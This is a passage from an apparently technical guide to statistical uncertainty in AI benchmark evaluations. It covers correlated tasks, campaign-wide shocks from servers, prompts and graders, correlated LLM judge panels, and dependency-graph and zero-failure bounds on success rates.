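Other measurements on the same units can also show which units are related. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this using 50 outcomes, such as income, unemployment and poverty, for 3,060 US counties. San Francisco resembled distant New York more than rural North Dakota, while Modoc County, a farming area in California, resembled distant rural counties more than nearby cities. Grouping counties by state would miss these similarities between distant counties.

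Their method has four main steps:

1. For each of the other outcomes, calculate how far every county is from its predicted value, and put these deviations on a common scale.
2. Remove the part of each outcome that the outcome of interest can predict, so that chance errors in the latter do not influence which pairs the method selects.
3. For every pair of counties, calculate the correlation of their deviations across outcomes.
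4. Calculate the variance for the outcome of interest, including covariances only for pairs whose correlation is above a threshold in absolute value.

The other outcomes determine only which pairs of counties count, and the size of each covariance comes from the outcome of interest. The method mainly assumes that all outcomes have the same pattern of correlation between counties. It also assumes that most pairs are unrelated.

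The threshold has to exclude most unrelated pairs without losing too many related ones. A threshold of zero includes every pair, which makes the estimated variance of an average exactly zero because deviations from the average sum to zero. A very high threshold leaves out real covariances. Setting the threshold too low or too high usually makes the variance estimate too small, so DellaVigna and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the largest estimate after subtracting a penalty for noise. Without the penalty, low thresholds would often give the largest estimate by chance.

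They tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets with correlations taken from the real counties:

| Method | Average standard error relative to the true one | False positives of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Counties independent | 0.50 | 34% |
| Grouping by state | 0.54 | 29% |
| Counties within 150 miles related | 0.55 | 30% |
| Spatial principal components | 0.54 | 18% |
| Multiple outcomes | 0.91 | 9% |

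The new method's standard errors were much closer to the truth, though still 9% too small on average. As DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation suited their method. The other outcomes had exactly the right pattern of correlation and most pairs of counties were unrelated, but neither condition is certain to hold in real data.

They also re-analysed seven published studies of US counties. The method gave standard errors 18% to 106% larger (median 39%) than those calculated with no allowance for correlation between counties. The true standard errors are unknown, so a larger estimate is not necessarily more accurate. In most of these studies, the standard error was even larger when the method also allowed for correlation between every pair of counties in the same state.

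### An extrapolation to many models on the same tasks

An analyst could adapt this method to AI evaluations, with tasks in place of counties and earlier models in place of the other outcomes. This is an extrapolation, since DellaVigna and colleagues studied only economic data. From each earlier model's score on each task, the analyst would subtract the model's average and the task's average, then add back the overall average. This removes the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Suppose these are the results, in percentage points, for six models on three tasks from a large benchmark:

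| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +15 | −10 |
| 2 | +10 | +15 | +20 |
| 3 | 0 | +5 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | +10 |
| 5 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| 6 | −20 | −20 | +10 |

Models that do unexpectedly well on task A also do so on task B, and the correlation is 0.95. Task C has a correlation of 0 with A and 0.05 with B. The analyst would treat A and B as related and use

variance = (1/n²) × [ sum of e_i² + 2 × sum over related pairs of e_i × e_j ]

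where e_i is the deviation of the new result on task i from its average. Pairs that share a recorded source should count as related whatever their correlation.

The formula works better for comparing two models than for one model's success rate. Subtracting task difficulty is necessary, because otherwise any two hard tasks would look related. But the subtraction also removes any similarity in difficulty between tasks from the same source. When the new result is the difference between two models, most of the difficulty cancels anyway. Suppose a new model's lead over an older one is 30 points above its average on task A and 20 above on task B. The pair then adds 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 to the bracket, while the two tasks on their own add 900 + 400 = 1,300.

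The key assumption is that the same tasks are related for the new model as for the earlier ones. This could be false if the new model is the first to use a web browser, because tasks that need the browser would then be related only for this model. The resulting interval would be too narrow. Tasks that all the earlier models passed, or all failed, provide no information about which tasks are related.

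Finding related pairs also takes many models. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, each related to four others with a correlation of 0.3. With 30 unrelated models, a correlation threshold of 0.36 would wrongly link nearly 1,000 unrelated pairs (about 5% of them) and find only about 36% of the 400 related ones. The standard error would be roughly a fifth too small. With 300 unrelated models, a threshold with the same false positive rate would find nearly all the related pairs.

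Models from the same family provide much less information than the same number of unrelated models, because they often share training data and methods. In the extreme case where the 30 models come from five families with identical members, there are effectively only five models, and more than half of the pairs of unrelated tasks would exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold would remove many false links but also more of the true ones. A large family can also make tasks look related because its members share a weakness that the new model doesn't have.

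*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examines such similarities among 18 models from six families. Its measures include the overlap between the tasks two models fail and, for multiple-choice questions, which wrong answers they choose. An analyst could use similar measures to find near-duplicate models and then average each family's scores before correlating tasks. Leaving out one family at a time would show which correlations depend on a single family.

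Models closely related to the new one may add little, even if their scores are accurate. In one of the economic studies, on social mobility, DellaVigna and colleagues found that 15 alternative measures of mobility hardly changed the standard error, because the measures varied little once the part predicted by the main outcome was removed. The most useful outcomes were related to the main one but not nearly identical to it.

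Earlier models' scores can reveal only lasting relations between tasks. If a server fault affects ten otherwise unrelated tasks during the new campaign, the analyst has to find that link in the campaign's own log.

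## Handling shocks that reach every observation

When a server fault affects every run in a campaign, all the runs belong to one group, however many there are. None of the intervals calculated so far accounts for such a shock. The shock cancels out of comparisons within a campaign. The analyst has four options, each with drawbacks: limit the claim to the conditions of the campaign, repeat the campaign, estimate the shock from other data, or compare models that faced the same shock.

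### How large these shocks are

All the runs in a campaign usually share a grader, a system prompt, a model version, a set of servers and a harness, the software that runs the tasks and collects the results. Of these shared influences, computing resources have been measured most carefully. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource limits, with the same model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than when the recommended limits were strictly enforced (p < 0.01).

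Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits raised success by almost 4 more points because agents could install large packages and run memory-intensive tests. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points. Tight limits therefore cause some infrastructure errors and also make the test harder.

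On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, agents scored 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. If every memory setting had all 2,270 attempts, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 1 point from chance variation, so it is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but they have not measured it.

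Prompts and graders can matter as much. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a single instruction to keep responses short lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations had found no loss. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce research results, and 95% after engineers fixed several faults and used a less restrictive scaffold. One fault was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…".

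Infrastructure difficulties can also remove tasks from the result. The research group Epoch AI reports that, because of such difficulties, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

To use such figures in an interval, the analyst must convert them into a standard deviation between campaigns. If each campaign had an equal chance of strict limits or no limits, the 6-point gap would give a standard deviation of 3 points. But Anthropic chose those extremes deliberately, and found a spread of just under 2 points across the moderate settings, so ordinary campaigns probably vary less from this cause than the 6-point gap suggests.

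Chance variation between reruns can look like a shock. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one run per task had standard deviations above 1.5 points. Independent runs could produce that much variation. With 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points requires an average variance of only about 0.11 between attempts at the same task, and the maximum for a pass/fail result is 0.25. Only variation beyond what independent runs would produce is evidence of a campaign-wide shock.

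### What a 3-point shock does to the interval

Suppose that conditions shift the success rate in the running data set by the same amount in every run, with a standard deviation of 3 points between campaigns. For a claim about new environments under new conditions, the variance of the average is

Var(average) = 0.0009 / 1 + 0.021 / 12 + 0.042 / 60 + 0.147 / 1,200

The first term is the variance of the shock divided by the number of campaigns. Including it raises the 95% margin from 9.9 to 11.5 points. Adding environments reduces every term except the first, so the margin stays above 1.96 × 3 = 5.9 points however many are added.

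| Data from one campaign | Margin without the shock | Margin with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 12 environments, 1,200 runs | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 24 environments, 1,200 runs | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 120 environments, 12,000 runs | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited environments and runs | 0 | 5.9 |

These margins use the normal multiplier. Allowing for having only 12 environments changes the first row to 11.2 and about 12.3 points.

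Ignoring the shock does more harm when the claim is narrow. The interval of plus or minus 9.9 points would still contain the true rate for new environments about 91% of the time. For the same 60 scenarios under new conditions, the interval of plus or minus 2.2 points would contain the true rate only about 50% of the time, because the shock is much larger than the chance variation between runs.

### Limiting the claim to the conditions tested

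The easiest response is to claim only that the result holds under the conditions of this campaign. The shock is then part of what the evaluation measures, and the margins of 2.2 and 9.9 points remain correct. *Nonparametric Regression with Common Shocks* gives this a theoretical basis by proving, for one class of estimators, that with more data the estimate approaches the expected value given the shocks that occurred.

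The narrower claim is useful to a company that will run the agent on the same servers with the same limits. Other readers need a description of the conditions, and a list of settings may not be enough. Anthropic used the resource figures that Terminal-Bench recommends, but its system stopped any program that exceeded them, while the official leaderboard's system let programs exceed them briefly. The two systems gave different scores.

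Narrowing the claim does not make a faulty measurement useful. Opus 4.5's 42% on CORE-Bench was accurate for that grader and scaffold, but few people would want to know how it performed with them. If nobody has identified the relevant conditions, the analyst can report little more than the date of the campaign, and readers cannot tell whether their own conditions are similar.

### Repeating the campaign under new conditions

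If evaluators repeat the campaign under independently drawn conditions, the analyst can treat each campaign as a group and apply the t-test to the campaign averages without knowing the size of the shock. Suppose the claim covers the same 60 scenarios under varying conditions. With 1,200 runs per campaign, the campaign averages have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, almost all of it from the shock.

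Three campaigns leave two degrees of freedom, so the t multiplier is 4.30. If the observed standard deviation equals the true one, the margin is 4.30 × 3.2 / √3 = 7.9 points. But a standard deviation estimated from three averages is imprecise. In 95% of cases, it would fall between 0.5 and 6.1 points, and the margin would vary in proportion.

Smaller and more numerous campaigns are a better use of the same runs:

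| Design | Total runs | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign, shock ignored | 1,200 | 2.2 (too narrow) |
| One campaign, shock known to be 3 points | 1,200 | 6.3 |
| Three full campaigns, shock estimated | 3,600 | 7.9 |
| Ten campaigns with two runs of each scenario, shock estimated | 1,200 | 3.3 |

Ten small campaigns need no more runs in total than the original, although starting each afresh may take extra time and money. They help less with a claim about new environments if all ten use the same 12. The margin then falls only from 11.5 to 10.1 points, and the analyst has to combine the variation between campaigns with the variation between environments, as for crossed tasks and users.

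The conditions have to be independent draws. Ten campaigns on one afternoon may share the same server load, and Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days. Even several days may not be enough if a shared cause changes slowly. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a lower default reasoning effort from 4 March to 7 April 2026, so campaigns on ten different days in that period would all have used the lower setting unless the evaluators chose the effort themselves.

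Repeating an evaluation does not help detect a fault that is the same in every repetition. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Every repetition includes the same broken tasks, so comparing results between campaigns would not reveal them.

### Panels of judges and repeated ratings

When the grader is a language model, using several graders may look like a cheap way to get independent conditions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. Kish's formula, applied to the votes on one item, gives

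effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With unlimited judges of this kind, the number would approach 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. The predicted figure for a panel of independent judges with the same error rates was about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Judges from different companies were almost as strongly correlated as judges from the same company, so mixing companies helped little.

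Asking the same judge again adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked each of seven models to rate ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the half of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the judge with the lowest correlation under the standard prompt, Kish's formula implies that ten more ratings would raise this equivalent only from 1.81 to 1.89.

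These figures describe the votes on one item and do not reduce the number of items. Kohli's panel gave each of 1,000 items the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. It would be wrong to multiply 1,000 by 2.18 / 9 and report 242 effective items, because judges who all misread one item won't necessarily make a similar error on the next. If errors on different items are independent, they average out as items accumulate, even when all the judges agree on each item.

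A bias that affects every item does not average out, and these correlations do not measure it. Kohli calculated them from deviations from each judge's own average error rate, which removes any leniency that raises the error rate equally on every item. A panel could therefore have nearly independent errors and still overstate an agent's success rate by 10 points. Detecting such a bias requires comparing the judges' verdicts with a more accurate source.

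### Estimating the shock from other data

Economists face the same problem when they study households in a single year. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco, 2015) considers households that invest in a risky asset. Each household's return is the sum of a market-wide shock and an individual part. One year's data contain only one market shock, so differences between households show only the individual risk. An economist who mistakes this for the total risk will overestimate the households' risk aversion. In simulations of a larger economic model, ignoring the shocks made estimated risk aversion five to six times too high.

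When a shock reaches every observation in a single year of data, one solution is to estimate the shock's distribution from a long time series and use it in the analysis of that year. The standard errors then include the uncertainty from both the time series and the single year's data. The method performed well in simulations when the time series was long enough.

In AI evaluations, earlier campaigns can serve as the time series. Suppose the averages from earlier campaigns, each with the same 60 scenarios and 1,200 runs, had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If chance variation between runs contributes a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the shock's standard deviation is √(3.2² − 1.1²) = 3.0 points. With five campaigns, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that estimate would be 7.5 points. With ten it would be 5.1, and with 30 it would be 3.9, but few evaluators have run the same evaluation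 30 times under conditions that still resemble today's.

When evaluators suspect a particular cause, an experiment can be more informative than old campaigns. They can run part of the evaluation under two settings, as Anthropic did with memory limits, and measure the shift directly. The experiment doesn't measure the effects of causes that nobody thought to vary.

To estimate a grader's bias, people can grade a random sample of the runs. Suppose they check 120 of the 1,200 runs and disagree with the grader on 10% of them. The analyst subtracts the average difference between the grader's scores and the human scores from the overall success rate. If disagreements are independent, this correction has a standard error of about 2.9 points, nearly as large as the 3-point shock. Checking 480 runs would halve the standard error.

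Checking a grader against true labels is worthwhile when the grader is unreliable. Zhang and Martinez estimated the share of correct answers from the models' ratings alone, then added the true labels for 10% of the items. Where the models did better than chance, the labels reduced the average error from 12.2 to 2.7 points. This probably overstates the benefit, because the labelled items had almost the same share of correct answers as the full set, which a random sample would not guarantee. Zhang and Martinez note that methods such as prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's ratings with a random sample of human labels, do not assume anything about how the model errs.

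### Comparing two models under the same shock

If a shock changes two models' scores equally, it cancels out of the difference between them. The short-response instruction in Claude Code lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 equally, so it would hardly have affected a comparison between them.

When the shifts are unequal, part of the shock remains. If each model's score shifts with a standard deviation of τ, and the two shifts have correlation r, then

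standard deviation of the shift in the lead = τ × √(2(1 − r))

With τ at 3 points, the shock adds an error of 1.3 points to the lead at r = 0.9 and 3 points at r = 0.5. When r is below 0.5, the shock adds more error to the lead than to either score alone.

The measured effects of a shared shock often differ between models. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, sealed off code history and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. Opus's lead therefore grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points. The effect of resource limits also varied between Anthropic's models. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of packages and ran out of memory, while others wrote the calculation with the standard library.

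A grading fault can favour some models over others. Anthropic describes tasks in a METR benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but passing required exceeding it. Models that followed the instructions, such as Claude, scored worse than models that ignored them.

Differences in ability can also make the shifts unequal. A shock that lowers the log-odds of success by 0.2 reduces a 50% success rate by 5 percentage points but a 95% success rate by only 1. The stronger model's lead would grow by 4 points, although the shock was the same for both models on the log-odds scale.

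The analyst can't tell from a single campaign whether the shifts were equal, because any difference between them affects the lead on every task. Evaluators can repeat the comparison under new conditions and apply the t-test to the leads. Leads of 4, 6 and 8 points in three campaigns would give an average of 6 points, plus or minus 5.0. Within each campaign, evaluators should alternate between the two models so that both face the same conditions.

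Most leaderboards report only one campaign per model, often under different conditions. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks unless the configurations are documented and matched. A fault as large as the one in CORE-Bench would not be caught by that threshold, because it could create a lead of more than 3 points.

### When a regression remains valid

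Analysts also use regression within a single campaign, for example to estimate the effect of giving the agent a new tool. Andrews (2005), in *Cross‐Section Regression with Common Shocks*, shows when the results remain valid. *A Conditional Approach to Panel Data Models with Common Shocks* (2016) summarises the finding that, when observations are independent and identically distributed given the shock, least squares approaches the true coefficient if and only if the errors and the explanatory variables are uncorrelated given the shock.

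If the condition holds, ordinary t-tests are valid in large samples. The shock may affect the precision of the estimate, but the estimated standard error changes accordingly. If the condition fails, the t-statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, even when the true coefficient is zero, so a false positive becomes almost certain.

Suppose half the runs involve long tasks and half short ones, and the two kinds are equally hard on average over campaigns. A slow server lowers success on long tasks by 10 points and a fast server raises it by 10, but server speed doesn't affect short tasks. The tool has no effect, but the evaluators switched it on for 80% of the long tasks and 20% of the short ones. In a campaign with a slow server, success falls by an average of 8 points in runs with the tool and 2 points in the others, so the tool appears to reduce success by 6 points. With a fast server,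 it appears to raise success by 6.

If slow and fast servers are equally common, these errors average to zero over many campaigns, but each campaign still gives a wrong answer. The false effect is about 2.3 standard errors from zero with 1,200 runs and about 23 with 120,000 runs.

Tossing a coin to decide whether each run uses the tool would solve the problem, because long tasks would then be equally common with and without it. Including task length in the regression would also work here, but only because length fully determines which runs the server affects. Analysts may not know which tasks are sensitive to a shock, and *TSLS and LIML Estimators in Panels with Unobserved Shocks* (2018) reports that no known test directly checks whether this sensitivity is unrelated to the explanatory variables. Random assignment makes this condition hold by design. But if the tool works better on a fast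 server, the estimate describes only its effect under this campaign's conditions.

Random assignment does not protect the average success rate from a shock that reaches every run. The average is the constant in a regression with no other terms, and the shock shifts that constant directly. With a 3-point shock and otherwise independent runs, a 5% test would reject the true long-run success rate in about 43% of campaigns of 1,200 runs and about 92% of campaigns of 100,000 runs.

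## Bounding a result when dependence is only partly known

Analysts often know something about the dependence in their data, but not enough to estimate its effect. They may know from the log which runs could be related, but not how strongly. Or they may have good reason to think dependence is weak overall, without knowing which runs it affects. Either kind of knowledge limits how far the average is likely to be from the population mean. Without either, the analyst of the 1,200 runs could only conclude from Markov's inequality that the success rate is at least 3.5%.

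### Known links of unknown strength

A dependency graph only has to show which observations may be related. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, point out that this is often much easier to judge than the strength of the relation. A bound proved by Janson (2004), in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, needs only the graph. For n scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) gives it as

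P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²n / χ)

where χ is the graph's fractional chromatic number, a measure of how densely the observations are linked. The same bound holds for averages below μ. Setting twice the right-hand side equal to 0.05 gives a 95% interval with

half-width = √(1.844 × χ / n)

If the scores are independent, χ is 1 and the bound is Hoeffding's inequality. In general, n/χ independent scores would give the same half-width.

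The ordinary chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the observations so that no two linked ones share a colour. Observations of the same colour are then independent. If runs in the same environment may be related, the running data set needs 100 colours, each used once in every environment.

The fractional version replaces the fixed colours with a random draw, as *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) explains. Each draw picks a set of observations with no links between them, and χ is the smallest k for which some way of drawing gives every observation at least a 1/k chance of being picked. For groups, χ is the size of the largest group. It can be lower than the number of colours. Five runs linked in a ring need three colours, but drawing one of the five unlinked pairs at random picks each run with probability 2/5, so χ is 2.5.

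The proof divides the 1,200 runs into 100 colours, each containing 12 independent runs, so the overall average is the average of the 100 colour averages. Hoeffding's method bounds the expected value of exp(s × error) for each colour average, where s is any positive number. Because the exponential function is convex, the expected value for the overall average cannot exceed the average of the 100 expected values. The bound for 12 independent runs therefore also holds for the average of all 1,200, however the colours depend on one another.

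| Runs that may be related | χ | n / χ | 95% half-width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,200 | 3.9 |
| Runs of the same scenario | 20 | 60 | 17.5 |
| Runs in the same environment | 100 | 12 | 39 |
| All runs | 1,200 | 1 | 136 |

The interval with the last half-width excludes no possible success rate, so this bound is useless when a shock reaches every run. With independent environments, the interval runs from 31% to 100%, whereas the t-interval on environment averages was 70% plus or minus 11.2 points. Much of the difference in width comes from allowing for the worst case, in which the agent always succeeds in some environments and always fails in the rest. The standard error would then be √(0.21 / 12), or 13.2 points, and the normal margin 26 points. The remaining difference arises because the bound is guaranteed to hold for any distribution and sample size. It is usually worth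 accepting the t-interval's normality assumption to get a narrower interval. Janson also gives bounds that use the variance of the scores. These help when failures are rare, but they help little at a 70% success rate, where the variance of 0.21 is close to the maximum of 0.25.

The graph bound is more useful for crossed data. Suppose 20 users each attempt all 60 scenarios once. Shared users and scenarios link all 1,200 runs, so ordinary grouping puts them in a single group. But 60 colours are enough, because each can cover 20 runs that share no user or scenario. The resulting half-width of 30 points is wide, but the interval remains valid where interactions between users and scenarios make the usual two-way intervals fail.

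Finding χ for an irregular graph can be difficult. Zhang and Amini note that the largest number of links at any observation, plus one, is a safe substitute. In the crossed example, each run has 59 links through its user and 19 through its scenario, so the substitute is 79 instead of 60 and the half-width rises to 35 points.

When groups differ in size, Janson's bound treats them all as if they were as large as the largest. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) improves on this, with an example of nine scores of which three may be related and six are independent. Janson's bound treats the nine scores as three independent ones. The improved bound counts each group's total as one variable whose range is the group's size. The squared ranges add up to 3² + 6 × 1² = 15, compared with 27 in Janson's bound, so the nine scores are worth 81 / 15 = 5.4 independent ones. For separate groups, the half-width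 becomes

half-width = √(1.844 × sum over groups of (group size / n)²)

This sum appears in Kojevnikov and Song's condition for estimating the long-run variance. If the weakest environment had 1,000 runs and the other 11 had 100 each, this half-width would be 68 points, compared with 94 from Janson's bound.

### A ceiling on the average correlation

An analyst who cannot list the links may still be able to limit the total amount of dependence. If every score has variance σ² and r is the average correlation over all pairs, then

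Var(average) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is Kish's formula applied to the whole data set, without requiring equal correlations. An upper bound on r gives the upper bound on the long-run variance that Kojevnikov and Song need for a valid test, provided the average is approximately normal.

The analyst can also work backwards to find the breaking point, which is the average correlation at which a claim stops being statistically significant. Take the claim that the agent's success rate exceeds 60%. The observed rate is 10 points higher, and a one-sided 5% test requires a lead of at least 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error must not exceed 0.1 / 1.645, or 6.08 points. Solving for r gives

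r = [ (0.0608)² × 1,200 / 0.21 − 1 ] / 1,199 = 0.017

Using the variance at a 60% success rate (0.24) would lower the breaking point to 0.015. Even with unlimited runs and the same 70% success rate, the breaking point would be only 0.018.

The table gives breaking points for three claims. The last two columns show what would produce each average correlation if it came from a single source.

| Claim: success exceeds | Average correlation of all pairs | Correlation within environments, if other pairs are unrelated | Standard deviation of a campaign-wide shift, in points |
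|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 0.017 | 0.20 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 0.070 | 0.84 | 12.1 |

These figures are easier to judge than an abstract correlation. In the running data set, the average correlation within environments is 0.14, so the claim of more than 60% holds but the claim of more than 65% does not. With the known variance components, the average over all pairs is 0.011, so the 60% claim would still hold if there were also a campaign-wide shock with a standard deviation of up to about 3.4 points.

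Weak dependence between many pairs of runs can matter more than strong dependence between a few. Only 1.6% of all pairs share a scenario, so if all runs of a scenario were identical and everything else were independent, the average correlation would be 0.016, just below the level that would overturn the claim. About 92% of pairs are in different environments, and a correlation of 0.02 between those would be enough on its own to overturn it. An analyst arguing for a ceiling on the correlation should therefore focus on what different environments share, such as the grader and the servers.

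The average may not be normally distributed even when the correlation is bounded, as the hidden time limit example showed. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality holds for every distribution, but it requires a lead of 4.36 standard errors instead of 1.645. The breaking point for the 60% claim then drops to a correlation of about 0.0017, or a campaign-wide shift of 1.9 points.

### Weak dependence of unknown form

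Sometimes an analyst can neither list the links nor justify a particular ceiling, but believes that each observation is strongly related to only a few others. Song (2018), in *Ordering-Free Inference from Locally Dependent Data*, developed a method for such cases, with data collected by web crawlers in mind. Leung (2021), in *Dependence-Robust Inference Using Resampled Statistics*, proved that it works under a more general condition. The simplest version is as follows:

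1. Draw R scores at random from the n in the data, with replacement.
2. Calculate the average of the drawn scores, and the standard deviation s of all n scores.
3. Use the interval: average of the draws ± 1.96 × s / √R.

Leung suggests using about √n draws. For 1,200 runs this is 35, and the margin is 1.96 × 0.458 / √35, or 15 points.

The method deliberately uses very little of the data. The error of the drawn average has two parts:

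drawn average − μ = (drawn average − full average) + (full average − μ)

Once the data are fixed, the draws are independent of one another, so the difference between the drawn average and the full average has a standard error of s / √R, however the observations depend on one another. The interval does not include the error of the full average. The standard deviation of that error is √(R × D / n) times s / √R, where D is the design effect. If R is √n and D stays below some limit as the data set grows, this ratio approaches zero.

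This is why Leung requires the error in the mean to shrink at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√n. There must be a limit on D, but the analyst doesn't need to know it. Kojevnikov and Song explain that their impossibility result for testing the mean doesn't contradict Song and Leung, because it concerns a setting with no such limit. A shock that shifts every score violates the condition. Song allows a common shock only if it leaves the mean unchanged.

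The running data set has a design effect of 14.7 for new environments, so the ratio is √(35 × 14.7 / 1,200) = 0.65, which is too large to ignore. The true standard error is 1.2 times the reported one, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 90% of the time. Song reasons that a small random subset of a large data set will contain few related observations, but here about 50 of the 595 pairs formed by the 35 draws share an environment.

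Leung found the same weakness in simulations with 1,200 individuals in 30 strongly dependent groups. A nominal 5% test based on the drawn average had a false positive rate of 9% to 18%, depending on the number of draws. Leung generally recommends a version that draws pairs of observations and multiplies their deviations, because it detects real effects more often, but its false positive rate in these simulations was 26% to 34%. With 200 individuals in 100 small groups, both versions had false positive rates of 5% to 7%. At the suggested number of draws, the test based on the drawn average detected a real effect 28% of the time and the version with pairs 73% of the time. A test that used the correct groups detected it 98% of the time.

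If the mean converges more slowly but at a known rate, the analyst can compensate by drawing fewer scores. In the running data set, 7 draws would bring coverage to about 94%, but the margin would be 34 points. The t-interval is far better when the groups are known.

The random draws also give two analysts with the same data different intervals. With 35 draws, the centre of the interval has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Song suggests repeating the draws many times and reporting how often the test accepts each possible mean. Leung describes an interval based on this, made up of the values that the test accepts in at least 95% of repetitions when run at, for example, the 4% level. This interval is valid in the limit of very large samples, but for the 1,200 runs it would be roughly 70% plus or minus 2.4 points, which is narrower than the interval for independent runs, and its coverage would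 be below 40%.

It seems better to keep the 15-point margin but centre it on the full average. This assumes a design effect of at most 34 (1,200 / 35). In the running data set, the interval would cover the true rate more than 99% of the time. Leung rejects a related test as impractical because the analyst would have to choose the size of the standard error. But the analyst also sets the interval's width by choosing the number of draws, and readers can more easily question an explicit ceiling on the design effect.

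### No failures in 300 runs

Safety tests often produce no failures. Suppose an agent completes 300 runs, ten in each of 30 scenarios, with the scenarios divided equally among three environments, and never fails. Every group then has a failure rate of zero, so the cluster-robust interval and the t-interval both have zero width. The intraclass correlation can't be estimated because the outcomes don't vary between or within groups.

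The analyst can still ask which failure rates would make this result improbable. If the failure rate is x and the runs form k independent groups, then

P(no failures) ≤ (1 − x)^k

The proof takes one line: if no run fails, then the first run of every group succeeds, and those k runs are independent, each with success probability 1 − x. The 95% upper bound is the value of x at which the right-hand side equals 0.05:

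upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| What is independent | Independent groups | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 1.0% |
| Scenarios | 30 | 9.5% |
| Environments | 3 | 63% |
| Nothing | 1 | 95% |

The bound of 9.5% applies to claims about new scenarios in the same three environments. It holds even if the environments have different failure rates, because for a given average failure rate, the product of the success probabilities is largest when they are all equal. For claims about new environments, the bound is 63%, so 300 runs without a failure are very weak evidence. More runs of the same scenarios would not lower these bounds. An upper bound of 1% requires 299 independent groups, and one run from each is enough.

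These bounds allow for the possibility that all runs in a group are copies of one outcome. An analyst who can justify a weaker correlation gets a smaller upper bound, but it also depends on how failure rates are distributed across scenarios. Suppose scenarios are independent and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The upper bound is about 2.3% if the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution, and 3.1% if some scenarios never fail and the others all have the same failure rate. Using the effective sample size of 81 in the formula for independent runs gives 3.6%.

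### Doubting independence in a Bayesian assessment

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem, and some of them treat independence itself as uncertain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider a protection system for a nuclear power station with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Their model has two unknowns: x, the probability that the system fails on a demand, and λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n successes in a row is

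P(no failures) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n−1)

If λ = x, the tests are independent and this probability is (1 − x)^n. If λ = 1, all tests have the same outcome and it is 1 − x for any n, as in the last row of the table above.

The assessor specifies a prior distribution for x and states the probabilities that successive tests are positively or negatively dependent. Many joint distributions of x and λ fit these beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the tests, that the system meets its target.

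Salako and Zhao gave positive and negative dependence a probability of 5% each. As tests without failures accumulated, confidence was at first almost the same as under independence. It then grew more slowly, reached a peak and fell towards zero. They prove that, with a continuous prior for x, confidence eventually falls in this way whenever positive dependence has a probability above zero. Doubts about negative dependence had no visible effect.

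A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities. With probability 75%, the system fails once in 100,000 demands and tests are independent. With probability 20%, it fails once in 10,000 demands, just missing the target, and tests are independent. With probability 5%, it also fails once in 10,000 demands, but all tests have the same outcome. The last column of the table shows the resulting confidence that the system meets the target. The middle column shows the confidence when independence is certain, with the 5% added to the 20%.

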